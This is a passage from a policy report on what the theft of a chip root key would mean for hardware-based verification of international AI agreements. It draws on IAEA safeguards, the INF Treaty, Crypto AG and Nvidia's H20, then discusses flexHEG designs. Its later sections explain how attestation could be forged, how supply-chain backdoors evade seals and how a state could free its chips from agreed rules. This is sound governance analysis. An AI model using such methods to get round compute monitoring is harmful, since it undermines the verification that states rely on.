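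Two products are a small sample, and they differ in more than customer demand. The limiter had a single purpose, which disappeared. Nvidia had adopted it voluntarily and could drop it without telling anyone, which a chipmaker under a legal mandate could not do. Neither company lost the key at the top of its chips' chain of trust. Still, SGX shows that a chipmaker can lose attestation keys repeatedly and publicly and still find it worthwhile to build the next version. This is evidence against the idea that a compromise necessarily ends investment, at least where customers are paying for the feature.

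A location check for AI chips would fall between SGX and Nvidia's mining limiter. It would use attestation, which cloud customers want, to give a government information that many owners would rather withhold. After a leak, those customers would press for a repair, but they would only need it to be safe inside a guarded data centre. Governments would also need protection against an owner with the tools and time to attack the chip. That protection would cost money and take up room on the chip, and no ordinary customer is asking for it. Intel gave up some of it in exchange for more memory, and other chipmakers will probably do the same unless a government requires the protection or pays for it.

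## Nuclear safeguards after Iraq, and an arms treaty that did not survive a violation

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a nuclear weapon while supervised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Governments kept the system and gave the agency more powers. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and by August 2019 the treaty had ended. In both cases governments had to decide whether an agreement was still worth keeping after a failure. Members of an agreement on AI chips would face a similar decision after a root key compromise, though neither earlier failure involved a cryptographic key.

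### An audit of what the state declared

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promise not to acquire them, and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where the material is kept. Inspectors then audit the declaration by comparing the records with the stock and measuring samples. They leave cameras and seals so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

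An audit of this kind can show that declared material is missing, but not that the state has declared everything. The agreements formally covered all of a country's nuclear material, but inspectors went to agreed points in declared facilities and learned little about the rest of the country. The IAEA could therefore give assurances only about declared material, and governments could easily think those assurances covered more.

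Iraq's safeguards agreement dated from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq kept highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, but Iraq hid part of its weapons programme from them there, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Iraq built other sites, such as Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, for the secret work and never declared them.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept inspections anywhere. The first team set out in May 1991. The IAEA later wrote in its bulletin that the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but the agency had no hard information. National governments held what little existed and now passed on sanitised versions, which pointed to uranium enrichment by centrifuge. The inspectors found a bigger effort that used electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that other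 countries had largely abandoned. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

The team also feared that Iraq had hidden the declared reactor fuel, but eventually accounted for it. The audit had mostly worked for the material it covered. Between two inspections, however, Iraq had begun preparing to extract uranium from the fuel for a bomb, and the war interrupted that work.

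Most of the Iraqi programme was thus an enforcement bypass. Iraq forged no seals and didn't need to, because it did the forbidden work where inspectors weren't looking. Iraq broke its promise, but the member states had also built a system that relied on the inspected country to declare which sites to inspect. An AI agreement that relied only on attestations from registered chips would likewise miss work done on unregistered ones, even if every key stayed secret.

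### Six years of reform

The first changes needed no new treaty. According to IAEA (2013), between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing board asked its director general to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and reaffirmed that existing agreements already gave the agency the right to have all peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. States had been able to wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived at a new facility to hand over its design. The board changed that rule in 1992, and the agency now wanted the design as soon as a state decided to build.

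North Korea soon tested the agency's new attitude. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 did not match the country's first declaration and suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in 1993 but left in 2003. According to PNNL, an American laboratory, Iraq and North Korea together convinced the agency that it was not equipped to find undeclared activities.

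In 1993 the board commissioned a broader plan, called Programme 93+2 because it was due in two years, in time for the conference that would decide the NPT's future. The British Acronym Institute records that in March 1995 the board separated the proposals it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. Two months later the NPT's members, who could have let the treaty lapse, extended it indefinitely. They also endorsed strengthening the ability to detect undeclared work.

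The measures that needed new authority went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved on 15 May 1997. Each state negotiates its own protocol with the agency and must then report on more of its nuclear industry, including activities that involve no nuclear material, and let inspectors into more places at short notice. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol also provides for multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and environmental sampling beyond declared sites. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in those particles can reveal enrichment that the state never declared.

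### Who joined, and who paid

By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Signing a protocol is voluntary, and the other 47 states still had none in force 28 years after the model protocol appeared. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* and its companion pages, while the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) calls the protocol and the older agreement together the current standard.

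With both in force, the agency can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It drew this conclusion for 75 of the 138 eligible states for 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. For the other 63, it could confirm only that declared material was in peaceful use, because it had not finished evaluating the rest.

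Governments can also give up the reform in negotiations. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the protocol, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The same article reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said other arrangements in preparation would come close to it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such access would not have helped inspectors find Tarmiya, because Iraq had not declared it.

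The IAEA gained funding more slowly than it gained powers. According to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the main Western contributors began imposing "zero real growth" on UN bodies in the 1980s, which let budgets rise only with inflation. This policy continued after the discovery in Iraq, and governments made no large exception for safeguards until 2003.

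For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA proposed a budget that kept pace with inflation, but its members agreed to no increase at all, which gave the agency 3.8% a year less than it had proposed. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, 39% of the operating budget. Some of that money may arrive late. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. The United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late.

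Iraq did not discredit safeguards, if participation is the test. Funding is harder to interpret because the budget squeeze began before 1991 and covers cancer treatment and crop science as well as inspections. The squeeze is therefore poor evidence that governments lost faith in inspectors, but it does show that states can support a verification system for decades without being willing to fund it properly.

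### The end of the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and stationed some permanently outside a missile factory. The treaty provided for 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001. After that each government relied on satellites and other intelligence.

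In July 2014 the US State Department declared that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile in the forbidden range. It gave few details, and American officials did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. A year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the basis for the accusation. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, to less than 500 kilometres. Each test might have been allowed on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

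Russia denied it and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés. The Americans stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. It counted American armed drones as banned cruise missiles, objected to the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests, and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to do so. Russia's claim about the launchers had some basis, because American ships fire Tomahawks from launchers of the same family, and 16 days after the treaty ended the United States fired one from such a launcher on land. Inspections might have settled the disputes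 over both the Russian missile and the Romanian launchers, but neither side accepted the other's terms.

The treaty's body for resolving such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, could act only with both sides' consent. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. In December 2018 America's NATO allies publicly endorsed the US finding of a violation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

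### Why one agreement outlived its failure

The quality of the checks cannot explain why the treaty collapsed while nuclear safeguards grew stronger. Inspectors in Iraq missed most of a weapons programme for years, whereas intelligence detected the Russian missile, if the American finding was right.

Agreement on the facts probably helped in Iraq's case. After 1991 there were photographs, seized documents and a defeated government that had to let inspectors in. No ordinary treaty gives inspectors that sort of access, so it would be the hardest part of the Iraq case to repeat. The United States could not show the world the 9M729 in flight, and it would not publish all its intelligence. It still persuaded its allies, but that did not save the treaty, which depended on Russia's consent.

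Iran is a more recent example of states accepting the basic facts but disagreeing about what to do. It has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and says that safe access is physically impossible. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such referral in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). After the 2006 referral, the council made demands and then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can veto any action, voted against the referral and said in a joint statement with Iran that it had no legal basis.

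The number of parties to each treaty also mattered. Iraq was one of well over a hundred NPT members, and the others still gained from one another's restraint after Iraq's violation and North Korea's withdrawal. The INF Treaty mainly constrained two powers, so once one of them had the banned missile, only the other was still complying.

The IAEA could reform because it had a permanent staff to work out the changes and a board that could make many of them without every member's signature. The INF commission had neither. But shared interest looks like the strongest explanation, because an institution reforms only if enough of its members want it to. Nearly every government, including Washington and Moscow, still wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb, whereas both INF parties had reasons to want the missiles back. Russian leaders had complained since at least 2007 that the treaty didn't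 bind Russia's neighbours, and President Trump complained that it didn't bind China.

Two cases can't establish a ranking, and these differ in almost every respect. Nor did the INF dispute discredit arms control in general. In February 2021, 18 months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons and had its own inspections. Russia suspended its participation two years later, during its war in Ukraine, for reasons that had little to do with the INF dispute.

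The theft of a root key might not be a violation by any member of an agreement, since the thief could be a criminal or an outside state. The agreement would then be easier to save, if the members could establish who stole the key.

### Should chips aim for evidence of tampering?

No chipmaker can promise that a processor will resist a government that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari therefore proposes borrowing the IAEA's standard, which accepts that equipment can be attacked as long as the attack leaves traces that can be found later. The protection should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and well-funded criminals, and it should make tampering detectable by states, which can cut chips open and rewire their circuits.

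The agency's seals illustrate the idea. The traditional kind is a small metal cap that closes over a wire. Staff photograph the random scratches inside the cap before issuing it. An inspector later cuts the seal off and brings it back, and staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Anyone with pliers can break the seal, but replacing it with a convincing copy is very hard. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

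Ansari's best argument for applying this to chips is that a state could attack one chip in a laboratory, but attacking thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive. Inspectors are also more likely to catch a state that alters many chips. Suppose a state has altered a fraction *p* of its chips, and inspectors examine *n* at random with a method that always reveals the alteration. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 have been altered, a sample of 300 will catch at least one about 95% of the time. If only 100 have been altered, the chance falls to 26%, but the state has also gained much less computing power.

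The calculation assumes that inspectors have a full list of chips to sample from, but inspectors in Iraq lacked a comparable list. Such a list would be harder to compile for chips than for uranium because, as Ansari points out, border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, while processors give off none for them to detect.

Late evidence of tampering is also less useful for chips than for uranium. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a uranium store can measure what is left. The IAEA inspects more often where a state could quickly turn its material into a weapon, so that it can raise the alarm while there is still time to act. A broken seal on a server shows that someone opened it, but not what it computed afterwards. If the owner used it to train a forbidden model, he can copy the model file and move it elsewhere. Inspectors would have to visit at intervals shorter than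 a training run, which may take only a few months.

Evidence of tampering is least useful against a root key compromise, because the thief never touches the chips in the field and their cases and seals stay intact. Supply-chain compromise, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, can also evade this kind of detection, because a backdoor added at the factory is already there when the inspector takes the first photograph.

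The metal seals do not have this problem because they have no master secret. Each has its own scratches, which the agency photographs and keeps on record, so a thief who learned to copy one seal would have to start again with the next. At some sites the agency adds a second, independent device so that it does not have to measure everything again if one fails. It recently approved such a system for a store of spent fuel in Brazil. Two attestations that depend on the same root key would not be independent in this way, but an attestation and a physical seal would be, provided that the inspectors rather than the chipmaker held the record of what the seal should look like.

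## State buyers and foreign equipment: Crypto AG and Nvidia's H20

From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and they weakened many of the machines to read the customers' messages. The press reported strong suspicions in the 1990s, and at least six governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but many others kept using the machines. China's internet regulator had much thinner evidence when it publicly questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. A government that buys a governed AI chip from abroad is in a similar position to Crypto AG's customers because it has to trust whoever holds the root key, and it may distrust the holder long before anyone steals the key.

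### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War from a cipher machine. The US Army's supplier built 140,000 of them. He later moved his business to Switzerland and opened Crypto AG there in 1952. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes an unwritten understanding in the 1950s under which Hagelin kept American codebreakers informed about his customers and new models. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in equal shares, and a law firm in Liechtenstein concealed the sale.

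*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, is the fullest public account of the operation. It draws on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence service. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines.

According to Crypto Museum, the designers weakened the encryption algorithm in most of the machines, so that someone who knew how it worked could break a message with enough computing power. These machines had no hidden switch and did not transmit their keys. The messages still looked properly scrambled, and the intended recipient could read them. Some favoured customers, including Switzerland and Sweden, received secure versions, so a government could not judge its own machine by another government's good experience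 with the same brand.

Crypto AG's owners didn't keep the weakness to themselves for long. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany shared details of the weakened algorithms in a secret alliance from 1976, and Swiss intelligence began collecting these details in 1993. The equivalent for a governed chip would be a signing key that spread from its official holder to several other states without the chip's owner noticing.

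The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. Miller attributes this to their suspicions about its Western ties, which were correct.

### An arrest in Tehran

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran on a routine trip on 14 March 1992, and the Iranian authorities arrested him. The sources disagree about the reason. Miller writes that Iran was acting on old suspicions about the company's machines. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* lists the grounds as spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, and says that the Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him to bargain for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested.

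Bühler spent nine months in prison, where interrogators questioned him three times a day. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million for his bail, and he returned home in January 1993. He had known nothing about the company's owners, but he suspected that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. He said so to journalists, and Crypto AG dismissed him in March.

A week later he telephoned Peter Frutiger, a former head of research whom the company had dismissed in 1977. Syria had complained about its machines, and Frutiger had apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA could then no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic and complained to the company, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of part of Miller's account.

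In March 1994 Bühler appeared on Swiss and Austrian television in a programme that accused the Americans and Germans of manipulating the machines. Frutiger spoke in silhouette. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied everything and argued that the German and Swiss governments, which were customers, would hardly buy rigged equipment. Both governments were customers, but that did not show that the machines sold to other governments were secure. According to the CIA's history, Grupe's performance may have saved the operation.

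The Swiss police investigated and by December 1994 had found no grounds to continue. According to Crypto Museum, a Swiss military intelligence official had earlier assured the CIA that he could ensure any inquiry found no manipulation. A later parliamentary inquiry found no sign that the government had improperly influenced the police, but found that Swiss intelligence had withheld what it knew from the country's political leaders during the police investigation.

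In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* named an NSA cryptographer who had visited the company under cover, and *Der Spiegel* ran a similar story in 1996. By then Bühler had settled with Crypto AG. He declared that his accusations had no basis and agreed to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press.

### Who left, and why others stayed

Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia were among the countries that cancelled or suspended their contracts during the publicity. Miller counts at least six. Some suspensions may have been short, and the 120 countries were not all customers at the same time, so one can't calculate the share of buyers that left for good.

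Iran, which had held the salesman for nine months, resumed buying almost immediately. Miller finds this astonishing, since American agencies could read 80 to 90% of the Iranian traffic they intercepted. It is less surprising if Crypto Museum is right that the arrest had little to do with the machines, because Iran would then have had no proof beyond the rumours everyone else had heard.

Proof was hard to find. A customer had Bühler's word against the company's, and the police had closed their case. Frutiger changed his story under questioning and eventually denied that he was the man in silhouette. A Swiss journalist's book about the affair lost credibility because it claimed that the founder's son had died suspiciously. Official reassurance was unreliable in this case, but a customer in 1995 could not have known that.

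Many governments also never got around to replacing the machines. Miller reports that this was especially common in poorer countries and was one reason the intelligence kept coming.

Changing supplier gave buyers less protection than it appeared to. Crypto AG's strongest competitor was Gretag, another Swiss company, whose machines the Western agencies couldn't read. Libya bought them, and other customers threatened to follow. Crypto AG responded by cutting its prices, and the agencies spread damaging stories about Gretag's products. Of the manufacturers that Crypto Museum lists from the leaked documents, only Gretag and an Australian firm, RanData, were outside Western control. The agencies owned or had some influence over the rest, including Siemens, Philips and Motorola.

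Turkey's experience shows that a suspicious buyer could still be deceived. In the 1980s Turkey wanted to replace a vulnerable system for its diplomatic messages with Aroflex, a secure machine made for NATO. When Siemens offered the civilian version instead, Turkey refused it, probably because officials suspected that it was insecure. The NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips then built Turkey a machine that looked like an Aroflex but was a modified version of the civilian model it had refused.

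Governments that could build their own machines had a better alternative to buying foreign ones. Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi market. This trend began before Bühler's arrest, and the company had its first year without a profit in 1987, so the scandal doesn't fully explain its decline. The company survived until 2018, but by the mid-1990s it would have gone out of business without American government money, so its survival doesn't show that customers forgave it.

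### The exposure of 2020

In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published the proof. Crypto AG's owners had broken up the company two years earlier, but more than a dozen countries still used its products.

Most of the commercial damage fell on a business that had little to do with the spying. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, had bought the brand and foreign business in 2018 and said he knew nothing of the CIA's role. Swiss officials suspended his company's general export licence, and in June 2020 the Swiss government postponed a decision on its pending exports while prosecutors investigated. In July a newspaper reported that the company was about to lay off 83 of its 85 staff. Because the government had largely blocked the company's exports, its collapse doesn't show whether foreign customers would have stayed.

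*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, found that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that it exported weak devices. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with details from the full report, adds that Swiss intelligence later used this knowledge with American consent, which the committee thought made Switzerland partly responsible. The committee also concluded that suspending the licences had no legal or factual justification.

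The committee advised the Swiss federal government not to buy encryption from foreign suppliers. It believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to Swiss authorities, because officials could inspect the equipment and even influence its design, which they could do only with a company that developed and built it in Switzerland.

Buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security, however. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, officials discovered that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to federal agencies and two large companies. SRF identified it as Omnisec, which Crypto Museum says the CIA also owned. According to the committee, what Swiss intelligence had learned about weakened algorithms helped officials find and repair faults in equipment that Swiss institutions used. It also helped that they could examine the machines.

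### A summons for Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on the performance of chips sold to China. The United States blocked its export in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip and to submit documents.

The regulator offered two pieces of evidence, neither of them a test result from a chip. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "already mature". The first claim is true, but Congress had not passed the lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act. The second, even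 if true, doesn't mean that Nvidia had put the technology in the H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely (Fortune, 2025). It then published its essay against built-in controls, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* interprets the essay as addressed at least as much to American lawmakers as to China. The magazine found no public evidence for the accusation. A reader comment on Schneier's (2025) *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was sceptical because the regulator had given so little detail.

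Another reader suggested that anyone who took the claim seriously should grind down a random chip layer by layer and look for extra circuits. China presumably has laboratories that can do this, and no such finding is public. But an examination would clear only the chips examined, and it could not rule out a function added later through signed firmware. The owner can refuse new firmware, but would then miss the fixes it contains.

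Foreign buyers have since gained better grounds to worry about American control of American chips. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to run its location software, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, Eastland reports, Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up one aim as tagging every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". But a published requirement is different from a secret backdoor, and none of this shows that the H20 had a hidden function in 2025.

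### Three reasons for buying fewer American chips

China might buy fewer Nvidia chips because it fears they are insecure, because it wants its own manufacturers to grow, or because the United States won't sell them. All three reasons applied in 2025 and 2026, so a fall in sales would not show how much the security accusation contributed.

The timing of the summons is weak evidence of whether the regulator's fears were sincere. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that it came two weeks after Washington approved H20 exports again, and days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. That looks like bargaining, or like help for Chinese chipmakers just as a competitor returned. But a regulator with sincere fears would also have had the most reason to act when shipments were about to resume.

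Chinese substitutes made the accusation easier to act on. When Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell the H20, it argued that it had to compete with similarly capable Huawei chips already on sale in China. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because the argument for American export controls is weaker if China can make equivalent chips. If Nvidia was right, a Chinese buyer could avoid the H20 without losing much. Doubts about the H20 would also have helped Huawei, whether or not the regulator believed them.

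American policy affected sales directly. The Trump administration later began licensing sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to Chinese customers case by case, but Nvidia said in its latest earnings call of 2026 that it had stopped selling the chip under those licences. The AI Overwatch Act, which was in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act in December, would block sales to China for at least 18 months of chips as advanced as Blackwell, the generation after the H200. In November the Commerce Department took a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using large clusters of such chips in other countries.

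Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Yet it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, who does not say which chips they were. Sales were still large 15 months after the summons, so the accusation did not end Chinese purchases from Nvidia, although it may well have reduced them. We can't tell by how much without knowing what Chinese companies would have ordered if neither government had intervened.

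A clearer test of China's fears would be a chip that Washington was willing to sell without limit and Chinese companies could not replace. If Beijing still told them not to buy it, the security motive would have to be strong. The H20 did not meet these conditions because the United States had deliberately restricted its performance.

### Distrust before a theft, and dependence after it

The governments that dropped Crypto AG in the 1990s acted on press reports, which the company denied and the Swiss police had not confirmed. The Soviet Union and China acted on less evidence. A governed AI chip could likewise lose foreign customers even if its root key were secure, because Americans held the key. Better protection against theft would not reassure those customers, since they fear the key's lawful holder.

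The theft of a root key might change little in Beijing, because a government that already assumes Washington could control the chip has not been relying on the key's secrecy. It would matter more to governments that trust the United States but not an unknown intruder. They would have to decide whether the repair was good enough, many of them without a laboratory capable of checking it.

Some buyers would probably stay even if they were not convinced. Crypto AG's remaining customers had poor alternatives, or thought they did, and they could put off the decision because a weak cipher machine went on working normally. An attestation system with a stolen key would also appear to work normally, so its buyers could delay in the same way. Delay would be harder with an operating licence, because if the key holder refused to renew it, the owner's machines would stop and a dispute over trust would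 become an emergency within hours or days.

The Swiss committee's remedy could be adapted for buyers who can't make their own chips. The manufacturer could let a foreign government's engineers examine the firmware and check that the chip runs the version they examined. Petrie's proposal for joint signatures would go further if the buyer's government held one of the keys, because nobody could change the firmware or the licence terms without its consent. The United States would be unlikely to offer this to a country it was trying to restrict, but it might offer it to an ally.

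American export limits also affect how much suspicion can reduce purchases. A buyer limited to the H20 loses little by switching to a similar Huawei chip, while a buyer with access to Nvidia's best processors would lose a lot. If a root key were stolen, the customers most able to leave Nvidia could therefore be those whom Washington had allowed to buy only its weakest chips.

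## What a compromise would do to an agreement between states

No publicly known agreement between states relies on functions built into AI chips. The United States and China, whose consent such an agreement would need most, have so far agreed mainly to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements.

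On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents' next meeting was due in mid-December in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

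A treaty that depended on chips would require far more trust than this. Such treaties have been proposed only in research papers, which discuss at length how rivals might come to trust the hardware but say little about what those rivals would do if someone stole a key.

### How rivals might come to trust a chip

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, describes a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that would observe what an AI chip was doing and check it against agreed rules. A protective case would either show signs of tampering or disable the chip in response. The processor could sign a certificate that the owner had kept to a limit on, say, the size of training runs, without revealing the model or the data.

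Rival governments would want to know that the guarantee processor had no backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to reassure them. States could review an existing open design. They could create a new one together and make each side justify every choice, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness. Or each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both and lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own processor and the case enclosing both.

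The last design would also limit the damage from a root key compromise, as long as the two processors had different root keys. If a thief loaded false firmware onto one processor, its output would not match the other's. The thief could still sabotage devices by using that mismatch to make them lock down. *Technical Options* acknowledges a similar risk when it suggests using processors from several manufacturers.

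States would share control of the rules as well. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers", and the manufacturer puts their public keys into each guarantee processor at assembly. Every approver must sign each new version of the firmware, which contains the rules. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, so owners can't keep using an old one forever. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

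How much a thief could do with a root key would depend on the type of agreement. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, chips prove what they have computed but don't block any work, so a thief could use the key to hide a violation. Under a ruleset-based agreement, chips block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving every other state bound by them. They think this possibility alone could keep major states from joining, and that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond immediately. They are describing a software or firmware vulnerability, but a stolen root key could have the same effect.

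*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and colleagues, relies less on any single device. It proposes six verification layers. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use separate equipment, namely sensors that measure things like power use and taps that intercept data travelling between chips. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and say that each could verify compliance by itself if fully built.

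They write that security features inside chips face "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and that states might have to replace insecure chips. They expect that cheats could probably get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whether whistleblowing works, for example, depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are.

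In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly see protecting each chip's private key as the main security problem for location checks. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras with existing technology if governments let them in. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to depend mostly on people, and its members would lose less from a stolen key than members of a later agreement that relied on chips.

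### Four ways to lose control of a key

Suppose an American company holds the root key for chips in both American and Chinese data centres, and an unknown intruder copies it. The intruder, or anyone who buys the key from him, could then forge reports from the chips. China would blame the United States for carelessness and might suspect worse, since the American government could perhaps have made the company forge reports all along and could now blame the intruder for any forgery that came to light. If the theft were real, however, the United States would lose a great deal, because it could no longer trust reports from Chinese chips. Most of the evidence would be in the company's logs, which the intruder might have altered, as at DigiNotar. The two governments could agree on the facts only if the company opened its systems to foreign investigators, which it would be very reluctant to do just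 after a break-in.

The thief might instead be a member of the agreement. It would gain most while the theft was undetected, because the other members would still believe its reports. If they found out, they would accuse it, but it would deny the theft, and the proof would probably come from intelligence sources that the accuser wouldn't reveal. The United States had this difficulty with the Russian missile in the INF dispute. The members are therefore least likely to agree on the facts when the thief is one of them. A victim that discovered the theft might not complain, because it could then look for forged reports and use them to identify data centres worth watching. The theft also wouldn't prove that the thief had cheated, since an intelligence service might steal a key just to have it in reserve.

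If an outsider published the key, every member could forge reports, and so could smugglers, so the publication itself would give no member an advantage over the others. Anyone could confirm that the key was real by signing a test message with it and checking the signature against the public key in the chips. The test would not show how long the outsider had had the key or who else had received it. Members would blame the leaker and the company that failed to protect the key, but wouldn't have to accuse one another. A public leak would make the reports of a whole generation of chips worthless, yet it would probably do less political harm than a secret theft. A secret sale would be much worse, because every member would be a possible buyer.

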